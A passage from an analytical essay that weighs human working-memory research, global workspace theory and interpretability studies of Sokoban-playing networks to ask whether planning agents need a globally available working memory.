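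In 1999, Louise Phillips and colleagues had people solve the Tower of London puzzle while doing a second task. Performance got worse when the second task demanded executive control, whether it was verbal or spatial. Slightly surprisingly, performance improved when people repeated a word aloud, which occupies little besides the phonological loop. Ken Gilhooly and colleagues later compared individuals on a five-disc version and found that performance correlated with visuo-spatial working memory but not with verbal working memory.

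I think these results are decent evidence that people use working memory to solve this puzzle, but fairly weak evidence about how much of it has to be global. A specialised spatial store seems to hold the imagined positions. The executive tasks interfered regardless of the material they used, so something more general is also involved, but it could be control of attention rather than a second store.

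### Four items and about five moves

Estimates of working-memory capacity have fallen since the 1950s, according to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*. George Miller suggested then that people can hold about seven items, and Nelson Cowan later argued for about four chunks, meaningful groups that a person treats as single items. The twelve digits 911 007 101 123 make four chunks for someone who recognises each group. Chen and Cowan's experiments, described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, support this account. When people could not rehearse silently, they recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or word pairs they had already learned.

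The number of items people can hold also depends on the material. They can recall around eight digits or nearly six concrete words, and can hold four or five colours but only one or two shaded cubes. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* reports growing agreement that attention sets the limit, but continuing disagreement about how to define and measure the attentional resource.

In the puzzle above, a player imagining a position has to keep track of three balls, the current subgoal and the length of the line already explored. These five items exceed the limit unless the player groups some of them, for example by treating "red on blue in the middle" as one chunk.

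With so little working memory, people can't plan very far ahead, and they don't seem to. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied a harder problem, a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a 4 × 9 board. The game has about $1.2\times10^{16}$ unfinished positions. The researchers fitted a computer model to each player's moves. The model scores positions by counting features such as partly completed rows, and builds a tree of possible moves by exploring promising continuations and dropping poor ones. It also leaves out features at random to imitate lapses of selective attention. The researchers defined planning depth as the length of the best sequence of moves in the tree, counting both players' moves.

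The model fitted individual players best with a depth of four to six moves, which probably overestimates how far ahead people concretely plan. The researchers point out that the model effectively plans only the first few moves in detail and often keeps searching after its choice has settled. When they gave it a more humanlike stopping rule, the estimated depth fell. Earlier studies had also found lower depths.

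Thirty people then played over five sessions and improved by about 90 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 ± 11 of those points and fewer overlooked features for 46 ± 12, so attention mattered about as much as depth. A second experiment, with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, is consistent with this. Players planned more deeply when they had more time but did not play better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

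The study did not measure working memory, and searching deeper need not mean that experts hold more in mind at once. Experts were better than novices at reconstructing the features that matter in the game, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that sharper representations let them evaluate positions faster and therefore search further. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places the result in a long debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. To the extent that expertise is recognition, it works like the compiled policies of the previous section, since a player who sees at once that a position is lost doesn't have to hold in mind the moves that would prove it.

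This counts against a strong reading of premise 2, in which a planner keeps the whole plan ready for use. People manage with a few concrete steps, a vaguer idea of what follows, and habits that make much of the search unnecessary. A weaker reading remains plausible, because the model predicted people's choices properly only when it included some search through future positions.

### Knowing the rule and not following it

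Goal neglect is the most useful human finding for distinguishing storing information from using it. In goal neglect, a person can state a task requirement but makes no apparent attempt to follow it. Clinicians had seen this in patients with major frontal-lobe damage, and in the 1990s John Duncan and colleagues found that it also occurs in healthy people.

*Binet's Error* describes their original task, which showed pairs of letters and digits in quick succession. Participants had to report only the letters on one side, ignore the digits, and watch for a cue that could signal a switch to the other side. Stringent checks established that participants understood and remembered the instructions, but they still often failed to follow them.

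Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, measured how common this is. They gave 88 adults two tasks with five rules each. A rule might determine which key to press for a certain kind of display. Before the tasks began, the researchers questioned participants about every rule and corrected them until all the answers were right. They counted a rule as neglected if the participant got fewer than 25% of the relevant trials right, a cut-off they acknowledge is arbitrary. By that standard, participants neglected 28% of the rules, but in 65% of those cases they could still state the rule correctly at the end. So in roughly 160 of the 880 combinations of person and rule, the rule was in memory but had little or no effect on behaviour.

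Slowness is unlikely to be the whole explanation for these people's errors, even though a new display appeared every 2.3 seconds. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2013) reports an earlier experiment by Duncan's group that points to another factor. Participants saw two digits, each inside a coloured shape. If the shapes matched in exactly one feature, participants pressed a key on the side of the larger digit. If the shapes matched in both features or neither, they did nothing. One group had also learned what to do when digits appeared without shapes, but was told that no such trials would come up in the main blocks, and none did. Both groups therefore did the same task, but the group with the extra instructions was much more likely to neglect a rule, typically by responding to a double match as if it were a single one.

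Duncan's explanation was that people turn instructions into a "task model", a limited-capacity structure in which rules compete for space. A weakly represented rule may then fail to guide behaviour even though the person can still recall it when asked. Bhandari and Duncan revised this account after splitting each task into two sub-tasks and adding rules to one or the other. In one sub-task, participants had to touch the box with a lower-case letter, or the dot beneath it if one appeared. They neglected rules like this more often when the same sub-task had additional rules about where to look, but additional rules in the other sub-task made no difference. Neglect developed over the first few trials, as participants turned the instructions into behaviour, rather than while they were hearing the instructions.

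On the revised account, the limit depends less on the total amount stored than on how well attention isolates the part relevant to each decision. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* found a similar cost when only one rule applied at a time. People missed more targets when the current rule came from a set of four than from a set of two. The two results are compatible if people treated the four rules as parts of a single task.

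Goal neglect seems to support premise 2 only in part. It shows that a stored rule can reach the process that answers questions but not the process that chooses actions, so in people, storage plus recall on request is not enough to guide action. It is less clear that *working memory* is what is missing. The task model has to hold an entire set of instructions for a whole session, including rules the person knows are irrelevant, and Duncan's group compared it to a kind of long-term memory that people can use quickly. In the study of 88 people, rule-following also correlated with fluid intelligence (the ability to solve novel problems) at 0.57 and with four standard memory tests at 0.35 to 0.45, though the correlation with fluid intelligence was not significantly higher than the one with the spatial test. Those tests may therefore miss some of what keeps a rule in force. A global workspace could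 explain how a rule gets from one process to another, but these experiments did not test for one.

### Putting the intention somewhere else

People also avoid relying on working memory when they can. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines offloading as physical action that changes a task's information-processing requirements to reduce mental demand. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder.

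Gilbert (2014), in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, tested whether offloading an intention protects it from interruption. Participants dragged ten numbered circles, in order, to the bottom of a box on the screen. At the start of each trial, they learned that one or three of the circles had to go to a different side. They could offload each of these instructions by immediately moving the circle next to its destination, so that its position would remind them when its turn came. Half of the participants also had to answer an arithmetic question partway through each trial.

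When people could set reminders, the interrupted group set more of them and remembered about as well as the other group, with accuracy over 88% in every condition. In a second experiment, Gilbert locked each circle in place until its turn, which made reminders impossible. Interruption then reduced accuracy, and the difference between the experiments was statistically significant (p = 0.011). The task tested only short-lived intentions, with delays of about 7 to 14 seconds, but performance on it weakly predicted whether people remembered to visit a web page over the following week.

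*Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a harder version of the task, people remember about 50–60% of the special circles unaided and 90–100% with reminders. Participants also had to choose between full points for unaided memory and fewer points for using reminders. To earn the most points, someone who scores 55% unaided and 100% with reminders should rely on memory when reminders earn 5 points instead of 10, but use reminders when they earn 6. On average, people chose reminders more often than would have earned them the most points. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* adds that the small burden of making reminders could become unacceptable if people made one for every routine activity.

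Offloading is good evidence against the idea that an intention has to stay in working memory until the person acts on it. The moved circle works like the pebble in the T-maze and has the same limitation, because the participant knows in advance which moment it is for. Offloading also doesn't show that people can *compare* plans without working memory. A Tower of London player could greatly reduce the load by sketching every imagined position on paper, but to choose between two sketches the player would still have to look at them and relate one to the other. The sketches remove the need to keep the positions in mind between looks, so premise 2 can only be a claim about the moment of comparison.

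### What carries over to other planners

Studies of patients, like ablations of an agent, can show what planning depends on in one architecture, but not whether other architectures need the same thing. More patient studies wouldn't change this, because all people share the same basic architecture. The limit of four chunks, for example, might reflect how neurons keep representations apart. A program that solves the Tower of London by search can store every position exactly, and it has no trouble with the tempting move because it has no habit to suppress.

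Some requirements come from the task, though, and these also apply to AI agents. Like the search programs of the previous section, a person searching for a plan has to keep track of the current line of search and the alternatives already tried, whether in a spatial sketchpad or on paper. The human data show one way to do this with very limited working memory, by chunking, searching selectively and relying on the surroundings, but they add little to the argument that it has to be done.

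Human evidence is stronger against general claims than for them. Goal neglect refutes the assumption that any system able to state a rule will also follow it. How often another kind of system fails to follow rules it can state is a separate empirical question. Asking the system to recite its rules can't answer that question, since the participants in Duncan's study could recite most of the rules they neglected.

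## What global availability adds to storage

Goal neglect shows that a stored rule may not reach the process that needs it. According to premise 3, nobody can know in advance which process that will be, so any process must be able to read any stored item. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988, is the best-developed account of how a system could do this. It is best known as a theory of consciousness, but only its claims about how information moves matter for planning, and those can be assessed separately.

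### A shared channel with little room

In Baars's theory, many specialised processes work in parallel, each on its own kind of information, such as images, speech or movements. Most of their results stay private, but some compete for entry to a shared workspace, which sends the winning content to all the processes. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) divides this into three stages. Uptake determines what enters the workspace, broadcast sends it out, and processing combines and changes the workspace's contents. The processes have to compete because the workspace has a fixed capacity, as *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (2023) explains.

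Suppose the coding agent had separate processes for reading test results, designing changes and keeping track of the user's rules. The test reader posts that a column is missing from `schema.sql`. The rule keeper receives the message, matches the file name to one of the user's rules and posts that rule. The designer receives the rule and looks for another fix. Nobody had to connect the test reader to the rule keeper in advance.

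*Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (VanRullen and Kanai, 2020) summarises a version of the theory that Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux, Lionel Naccache and colleagues developed for the brain. In this version, neurons with long fibres, concentrated in the prefrontal, parieto-temporal and cingulate cortex, carry the broadcast. When a stimulus is strong enough or relevant to the task, activity in this network rises abruptly and spreads widely, an all-or-none change called ignition. A weaker stimulus can still pass through the visual system to frontal areas that control behaviour. So even on this theory, information can affect an action without a global broadcast.

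A workspace can be a communication channel rather than a memory. Shanahan (2006), in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, compares it to the infrastructure of a communications network and denies that it is a unit that stores or processes information. Others who build workspaces treat them as working memory. The difference matters over a long horizon because a channel could deliver the rule about `schema.sql` to every process at step 1 and carry other things for the next 399 steps. Each process would then have to store its own copy of the rule.

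Broadcasting information to every module also does not guarantee that the modules will use it. In VanRullen and Kanai's proposed design, the workspace translates its current content into the format of every module, but only the modules connected to it at that moment act on the translation. For example, the sight of a tiger makes both the word "tiger" and a plan to flee available, but the system says the word only if the speech module is connected, and runs only if the movement module is connected.

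### How to tell a workspace from a busy hub

A component with many connections can look like a workspace without doing the job of one. Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, offers a formal test. It treats a candidate part of a network as a system with internal state $z_t$, which receives input $u_t$ from the rest of the network and sends back output $y_t$:

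$$z_{t+1}=Az_t+Bu_t,\qquad y_t=Cz_t$$

The matrix $B$ describes how the rest of the network affects the candidate, $A$ describes how the candidate's state changes at each step, and $C$ describes how that state affects the rest of the network. The product $CA^kB$ gives an input's effect on the rest of the network after $k$ steps in the candidate.

A candidate with two unconnected parts, one that only receives and one that only sends, could score well on separate measures of input and output. But $CA^kB$ would be zero for every $k$, so no input would ever reach the output.

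Kanai collects the products for different delays into one matrix, whose singular values measure the strengths of the separate routes through the candidate. If route $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the total strength, the effective number of routes is

$$D=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

$D$ is 4 for four equally strong routes and 1 for a hub that connects to everything but passes on a single signal. Kanai also measures how evenly the routes cover the possible pairs of senders and receivers.

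Kanai planted a four-node workspace in a synthetic network of 64 nodes, and these measures distinguished it from a dense hub, from nodes that only received or only sent, and from a combination of receivers and senders with no route between them. Kanai also applied the measures to recordings from four macaques, but only to check that they can be estimated from real brain data. In an agent, the same criterion would rule out a shared notes file that every process writes to but none reads, and a status line that reaches every process but only ever reports "running".

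### Planning by imagined action

Shanahan's architecture shows how a workspace could support planning. It controls a simulated robot among three coloured cylinders, with a camera whose view is so narrow that the robot sees only the cylinder straight ahead. One loop reacts to what the camera shows. A second loop predicts what the robot would see after an action and evaluates the result. A veto holds back any action whose score is below a threshold, which gives the second loop time to predict and evaluate outcomes.

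In one run the robot faces the green cylinder, and its reactive loop scores turning right above turning left. The veto keeps the robot from turning right at once, while the workspace broadcasts the image of the green cylinder to three areas that have learned what tends to follow what. One of them associates a right turn with the red cylinder, and the red image enters the workspace. This image activates neurons that represent punishment, so the score for turning right falls below the score for turning left. The visual system then reloads the green image and the process repeats, but this time the image of the blue cylinder enters the workspace and activates the reward neurons. The score for turning left rises above the threshold and the robot turns left, 23 update cycles (about 17 seconds) after the green cylinder came into view.

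The circuits that make predictions and those that evaluate them all read the workspace, so they respond to an imagined cylinder as they would to a visible one. This helps planning because each circuit can handle hypothetical situations without a separate mechanism. An imagined result can also trigger another prediction, which lets the system predict more than one action ahead.

But the workspace holds only the situation the robot is currently considering. While it holds the red cylinder, a separate visual buffer keeps the real scene, and the evaluation circuit keeps the lowered score for turning right. The player in the Tower of London example had to keep track of the real position, the imagined one and the result of the rejected line. Of these, the robot has only the imagined one in its global store, so it compares its options using mostly local information.

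Shanahan presents the system as a prototype and acknowledges that it ignores large parts of the space of possible plans and backtracks only crudely. It also can't represent an uncertain outcome, such as "red or blue", as a single content. It learned the associations it needed through scripted training. Most importantly, Shanahan did not compare it with a robot whose circuits were connected directly, which would be easy to build with three areas. The run shows that a workspace can support simple planning, but it gives no evidence that planning needs one.

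### Ninety translators or twenty

A practical argument for a shared workspace is that it reduces the number of connections between modules. Suppose a system has $n$ modules and each represents information in its own format. If every module sends information directly to every other, each ordered pair needs a translator, for a total of $n(n-1)$. If they all use a shared format, each module needs one translator into it and one out of it, for a total of $2n$. Ten modules would need 90 translators in the first system and 20 in the second. An eleventh module would add 20 to the first and two to the second. The shared format needs fewer translators only when there are at least four modules. With three modules the numbers are equal, and with two the shared format needs four translators instead of two.

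VanRullen and Kanai suggest how a system might learn such a format without many matched examples. The system translates an item from one module's format to another's and back, and training reduces the difference between the original and the result. The system could then relate contents from different modules that had never occurred together, such as smells and positions in a video game.

The count is an argument about resources, so it bears on what systems need within realistic limits, not in principle. It also favours a common format more than a common store, since ten modules could each have two translators and still send one another private messages. In practice, having to communicate through one narrow channel may lead modules to develop a common language. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) suggests this about the brain. Components of language-model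 agents, however, usually exchange text already, so this argument gives their designers less reason to add a workspace.

A shared workspace can also reduce computation. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) point out that the computation needed for attention between all pairs of modules grows with the square of the number of modules. With a fixed number of workspace slots, it grows in proportion to the number of modules. If 1,000 positions in a transformer all read one another, they make a million comparisons. If they communicate through eight slots, each position is compared with each slot once for writing and once for reading, which makes 16,000 comparisons. The saving here is in comparisons rather than translators, because the positions in a transformer layer already share a format. It is substantial if the eight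 slots can hold what the positions need to exchange.

### When nobody knows who will need a fact

Premise 3 rests mainly on a different argument, about not knowing in advance which module will need a fact. Suppose a system stores $k$ facts and any of its $n$ modules may need any of them. There are then $kn$ possible pairs of a fact and a module that needs it. If each fact is stored privately in one module, the module has the fact it needs in only $k$ of those pairs. With ten modules, all equally likely to need a given fact, the fact will be in the right module 10% of the time.

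One remedy is to copy every fact into every module. For 200 facts and ten modules that means 2,000 copies, which a computer can easily store. But the system must keep the copies consistent when a fact changes. A more serious problem is that each module must still identify which of the 200 facts is relevant to what it is doing.

Storing facts until a module queries them takes fewer resources than making them globally available, but something has to trigger the query. When the coding agent compares two designs at step 20, the comparison may not prompt it to check whether any files are off limits.

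A module can broadcast what it is doing, and whichever process holds a relevant fact responds. Shanahan connects this with what philosophers call the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out relevant information without examining everything the system has stored. In a workspace architecture, many specialist processes check for relevance in parallel, so no central process has to go through all the facts. This looks like the strongest reason for a workspace, although it moves much of the difficulty into the specialist processes, which still have to detect, for example, that a proposed design will eventually require a schema change.

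The system has to broadcast the situation here, but the rule can stay in one process's private store until the situation makes it relevant. A workspace with limited capacity would have to work this way. If it holds five items and 200 might matter later, at least 195 of them must be stored elsewhere at any moment. The workspace therefore can't carry most information across a long horizon. It can only control which stored items become available now.

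This splits premise 3 into two claims. If no one can predict which process will need a fact, the fact must be able to reach any process that needs it. It doesn't follow that the fact must be held in a shared working memory until then.

### Three ways to do without a workspace

A system can send information directly to the processes that need it. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* notes that neighbouring modules in the brain can probably communicate without using the global channel. A router could also choose recipients as information arrives instead of relying on fixed connections, but in a new situation it may have no way to identify which processes need the information. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a driver who feels an unfamiliar thud under the wheels. A general signal that something new has happened can interrupt the usual driving routines even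 if none of them has dealt with a thud before. *Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure* (2025) proposes, as a hypothesis, that repeated selection and broadcast would help robots respond to sudden changes.

The system can also retrieve information when needed. If it searches its records at every step, using the current situation as the query, no module has to trigger the search, but the search still has to match the situation to the relevant record. An error message that mentions `schema.sql` will probably retrieve the rule about that file, while a comparison of two designs that never names the file may not. A store that every process can search is already globally available in the broad sense used here, so retrieval is mainly an objection to the claim that the items have to be in *working* memory.

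Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, draws a related distinction between a workspace and a blackboard, which is a shared store that agents have to check for themselves. Any process can read an item in either one, but a workspace broadcasts its items, so they also reach processes that would not have checked for them.

Finally, in many systems the designer knows which process will need each item. If a harness tracks which files an agent has read only to decide whether to allow overwrites, a local variable is enough. Premise 3 is false of such items, and open-ended work contains many of them. For example, the line number in an error message is useful to the process that will edit that line and to almost no other. Goals and constraints, however, can affect nearly any decision. The argument from unknown use is therefore best taken as a case for making a few kinds of information globally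 available and storing the rest locally.

### Whether the bottleneck helps

Goyal and colleagues argue that giving globally available memory a small capacity has benefits, even though the limit may be one that brains can't avoid and computers can. When modules have to compete for space, only the most important signals get through. Competition also encourages modules to specialise, and restricting which ones can write to the shared memory helps keep its content coherent.

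They tested this by replacing direct communication between pairs of modules with a shared workspace in several kinds of neural network. They built these workspaces deliberately, unlike the J-space, a set of representations that researchers found in trained language models. In the most informative experiment, they varied the number of workspace slots in a network that was shown bouncing balls and predicted their movements. One measure was how well the network's internal representation distinguished the balls from each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

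| Communication | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, between pairs | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| Workspace, 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| Workspace, 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| Workspace, 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| Workspace, 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| Workspace, 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Five slots worked best, and two were worse than having no workspace. With ten, most of the advantage disappeared. Goyal and colleagues take the decline as support for a limited channel, and it does show that more capacity can hurt this kind of network. But a network with ten slots could in principle leave five unused, so the result probably reflects what the network learns easily more than any benefit of having fewer slots. The best number may also depend on the task, and its closeness to the human limit of about four chunks could be a coincidence.

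Their other gains were often smaller. In one task, a network had to track an object through a video in which other objects might cover it, and then identify its final location. This was their closest test of carrying information forward. A standard transformer was correct in 70.8% of cases and the better of two workspace versions in 71.3%, a difference about as large as the reported uncertainties. On pairs of Atari games, where a network learned one game and then another, adding a workspace improved the median score ratio by 13% on the first game and 11% on the second. None of these experiments tests planning separately from other abilities.

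*Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent* (2024) tested a workspace in an agent that moved through simulations of real buildings, looking for an object that made a sound, such as a dripping sink. The sound could stop before the agent arrived, so the agent might have to remember what it was looking for. It learned by imitating an expert program. At each step its working memory sent information back to the modules for vision and hearing, and an attention mechanism controlled what entered the memory. The baseline agent had similar modules and a working memory, but not the feedback or the attention mechanism.

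The workspace agent succeeded about 80% of the time at almost every memory size. The baseline was less reliable with a small memory but caught up as its memory grew, so on this task extra storage could make up for the lack of a workspace. Because the baseline lacked both the broadcast and the attention mechanism, the comparison can't show which of them helped when memory was scarce.

The researchers also trained separate classifiers to read the type of target object from each agent's memory. The classifiers' accuracy fell abruptly for both agents when the sound stopped, so the workspace agent's advantage with small memories doesn't seem to come from remembering the target for longer. The agents could still succeed after the sound stopped, perhaps because some were already close enough to finish the search by sight. The researchers conclude that the task is a poor test of working-memory capacity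 and suggest that a harder one might reveal benefits that this one did not.

Memory capacity affected how the workspace agent used attention. With a small memory, its attention mixed information from sight and sound and changed over time, whereas with a large one it tended to settle at the start of an episode and stay there. A tight limit apparently forces an agent to keep selecting, but in this experiment that gave it no clear advantage over an agent with a larger memory.

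### Chaining operations through a workspace

Planning often requires a system to use the result of one operation as the input to the next. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, studied this with single-digit addition. Their system has an input module, a module that adds one, and an output module, all connected to a workspace. To add 3 to 2, it should load the 2, send it through the add-one module three times, and output 5. For sums of ten or more, it should output only the last digit, so 9 plus 3 gives 2. A small recurrent network, the router, learns which module to connect at each step.

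The researchers then left some numbers out of training. In one condition, the system was trained to add numbers from 1 to 7 and then tested on adding 9. It did significantly better than an LSTM and a transformer in every one of these tests except training on 1 to 7 and testing on 8. Its internal states also changed step by step as it counted, while those of the LSTM and transformer barely changed, which suggests that those two networks had memorised answers.

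The workspace system's advantage in this comparison may come as much from a ready-made module as from the workspace. The researchers built the modules for these tests by hand, including one that adds 1 perfectly, so the system only had to learn which module to use and how often. The other networks had to learn addition from examples. A more complex version of the workspace system read handwritten digits and learned its own module for adding 1. It reached 90% accuracy on new images, but the researchers did not use it in the comparison.

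The workspace holds the current digit. The router receives the number to be added but not the contents of the workspace, so it must use its own recurrent state to track how many additions remain and when to stop, up to nine steps later. As in Shanahan's robot, the workspace passes intermediate results between modules, and private state controls the sequence. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen suggest extending the router so that it can respond to the workspace's contents.

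Shang's April 2026 proposal, Global Workspace Agents, applies the theory to language-model agents. In each cycle, one agent retrieves relevant memories, a second suggests several thoughts and a third scores them. A fourth picks one and decides whether to respond or run another cycle. If the system responds, a fifth agent writes the reply. The chosen thought goes into a shared short-term memory. When that memory grows too long, the system archives what it has learned in a searchable database and replaces the original text with a summary.

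Shang gives the architecture, equations, prompts and a step-by-step algorithm, but reports no controlled comparison of the system with another design or with a version that lacks the broadcast. The paper therefore does not test its claims that the system stays coherent and avoids getting stuck over long runs.

The algorithm also makes less use of broadcast than the theory behind it. Shang describes agents that watch the workspace and become active when they recognise something relevant, but the algorithm calls them in a fixed order. Most of them read the shared state, but the prompt for the agent that writes the reply includes only the user's input and the winning thought. This is close to a design in which the agent that will use each item is known in advance.

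The design's "Core Self", a fixed block of text that holds the system's goals and ethical limits, would help with a rule that has to last 400 steps. The system reinserts the block at the start of every cycle, so summaries can't alter it. But the designer writes the block beforehand, so a rule about `schema.sql` that arrived in a user's message would go into short-term memory instead, once the system had replied. A later summary could drop the rule, which would then affect the agent only if a search of the archive brought it back.

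## Trained networks that plan without a designed workspace

The systems in the previous section had a workspace because their designers put one there. A network that learned to look ahead without a central store is a more direct test of premise 3. If such a network plans while its parts exchange information mostly along fixed, local routes, then planning doesn't need a global store in principle. How much this matters for open-ended work depends on whether local information was enough for the network's task.

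### A memory cell for every square

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. An early push can therefore make the level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on this game from rewards alone, without a model of the game or a search procedure. The network's memory is a grid that matches the 10 × 10 board. Each square has memory cells in three layers, which together hold 192 numbers for that square. When a layer updates, the cells for a square receive the current picture and the state of that square and its eight neighbours. The network runs through the three layers three times before every move, for nine updates in sequence.

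Even with local reading, a signal can cross the width of the playable area before the next move. It can travel one square per update, for a total of nine squares, and the area is eight squares wide.

The network solved 99% of levels it had not seen in training. A version with ordinary LSTM layers in place of the grid solved 74%. In an ordinary LSTM layer, every unit can read every other unit, so the network with the more widely readable memory did worse. The wider access may not be the reason, because the LSTM version also had to compress each encoded picture from 3,200 numbers to 200 and probably lost spatial detail.

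Carrying a plan from one move to the next mattered little on these levels. Guez and colleagues trained a smaller version of the grid network whose memory they wiped at every step, and it still solved about 95% of the levels, as expected when the agent can see the whole board. They then built a harder set from levels that this memoryless network had failed in ten attempts. The full network, trained on levels of that kind, solved 91.5% of the harder set. It was also larger and ran more updates per move than the memoryless network, so memory is only one possible reason for its success.

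### Plans stored square by square

Researchers test whether a network has a plan by training probes, simple classifiers that predict its future behaviour from its internal state. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. A probe given only the cells for that square did nearly as well as one given the surrounding 3 × 3 patch, and both did far better than probes given the picture of the board. So the network stores each step of the plan at the square where the step will happen.

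The predictions for all the squares usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often with several growing at once.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a network of the same design on harder levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. To test whether the network used this information, they edited its state at a given square just enough to change the direction the probe predicted, and checked whether the box went in the new direction.

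| Content that the researchers edited | Probe's accuracy (F1, out of 100) | Edits that changed behaviour accordingly |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent's own movement | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Many of the failed edits to box directions would have trapped the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%. The network therefore uses the box directions as a plan. By contrast, the probe could predict the agent's own movements fairly well, but editing them rarely changed anything, so being able to read information from a network's state is weak evidence that the network relies on it.

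The last two rows concern the closest equivalent in these experiments to the "current subgoal" that a Tower of London player keeps in mind. If a central record of the next box controlled the agent, editing that record should have had a large effect. The probe may have missed the relevant representation, but the evidence so far favours a plan spread over the board.

This arrangement resembles the pebble in the T-maze, except that the marks are inside the network. The agent will need to know which way to push a box from a given square, and the network stores that direction in the cells for that square. Bush and colleagues expected something like this because Sokoban's rules are local, meaning that a square's next state depends on its neighbours. The layout of the board largely determines in advance where information will be needed, so the uncertainty behind premise 3 hardly arises.

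### Extra time before the first move

A network might store a plan without doing any planning when it acts, because it learned the solutions during training. Guez and colleagues tested this by making the trained agent do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from changes in the network's internal state. On medium-difficulty levels, the agent's success rate rose by about 5%. A simpler LSTM network didn't improve.

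Taufeeque and colleagues found a gain of 4.7% from six such steps and a slight decline beyond 16. The gain was larger on levels with longer solutions. The plan in the network's state also became longer and more accurate during the wait. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, its usual mistake without that time was to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

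The agent also creates some of this time for itself by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these cycles start in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early ones. The plan was worse than usual when a cycle began, and it improved about 60% faster per step during cycles than at comparable times. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained a version that was penalized less for standing still, it replaced many of its cycles with standing still.

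These results support a modest form of premise 2. For part of each level, the network holds an unfinished plan that it can revise, and interrupting the revision would make it act on a worse plan. The memory that holds the plan is large but local, and plans do not compete for a fixed set of slots.

### Pooling over the whole board

One part of the design does look like a workspace. Besides the local connections, Guez and colleagues gave the network a mechanism called pool-and-inject. For each of a layer's 32 output channels, the network takes the maximum and the mean over the whole board. It then passes these 64 numbers through a learned matrix and gives the result to every square at the next update. If $h_d$ is the output of layer $d$ and $W_d$ is the matrix, then each square $(x,y)$ receives

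$$p_d(x,y)=W_d\,m_d,\qquad m_d=\big[\max_{\text{board}} h_d,\ \operatorname{mean}_{\text{board}} h_d\big]$$

Every square contributes to $m_d$ and receives the result. Capacity is limited, since 64 numbers summarise 3,200, and there is a kind of competition, because only the strongest value in each channel determines the maximum. The network therefore has a crude form of broadcast. Pooling discards location, so it could convey to every square that some box is stuck, for example, but not directly which one. The summary also lasts for only one update unless the local cells store it, so pooling transmits information but is not itself a working memory.

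Guez and colleagues added pooling so that information would spread across the board faster than local connections allow. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study of the circuit that the network learns, describes the role of pooling in the same way. When Guez and colleagues trained the network again without pooling, it learned much more slowly at first but reached the same final performance. This suggests that the faster spread helps the network learn, but that a trained network can relay the information it needs through local connections alone.

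This is good but limited evidence that the architecture doesn't need the broadcast. Guez and colleagues trained the ablated network from scratch, so they didn't test whether a network trained with pooling comes to depend on it. Switching pooling off after training would test that. The original network solved nearly all the levels in the standard test set, so a drop in performance only on harder levels could have gone unnoticed. The board is also small enough for nine local updates to carry a signal from one side to the other.

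Even with pooling removed, the final stage, which chooses the move, takes the whole grid as input. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this stage with probes at every square and a simple rule for combining their outputs. The modified agent still solved 221 of 486 levels within the original size limits, and 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. The network can therefore solve some levels without a sophisticated final stage, but the move still depends on information from across the board.

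### One plan or several

To be a counterexample to premise 3, this network must also plan in the sense of comparing distant consequences. Bush and colleagues think it does. In one of their examples, the network first traces an obvious route for a box, then abandons it as infeasible and forms a longer one. They liken the process to a search from both ends that extends many paths in parallel.

Taufeeque and colleagues are more doubtful that the network searches. They saw plans change, but found no sign that it holds several complete plans at once, and no representation of how good each plan is. The benefit of extra time on a level also didn't correlate with the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine. They think the network mostly repairs a single plan until it works, but they have low confidence that it doesn't search, since it might use a different method.

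The two accounts describe most of the behaviour the same way, but their difference matters for working memory. A planner that repairs one route can fix each fault where it occurs, but the coding agent choosing between two designs at step 20 has to relate both to the same rule, which is harder to do locally.

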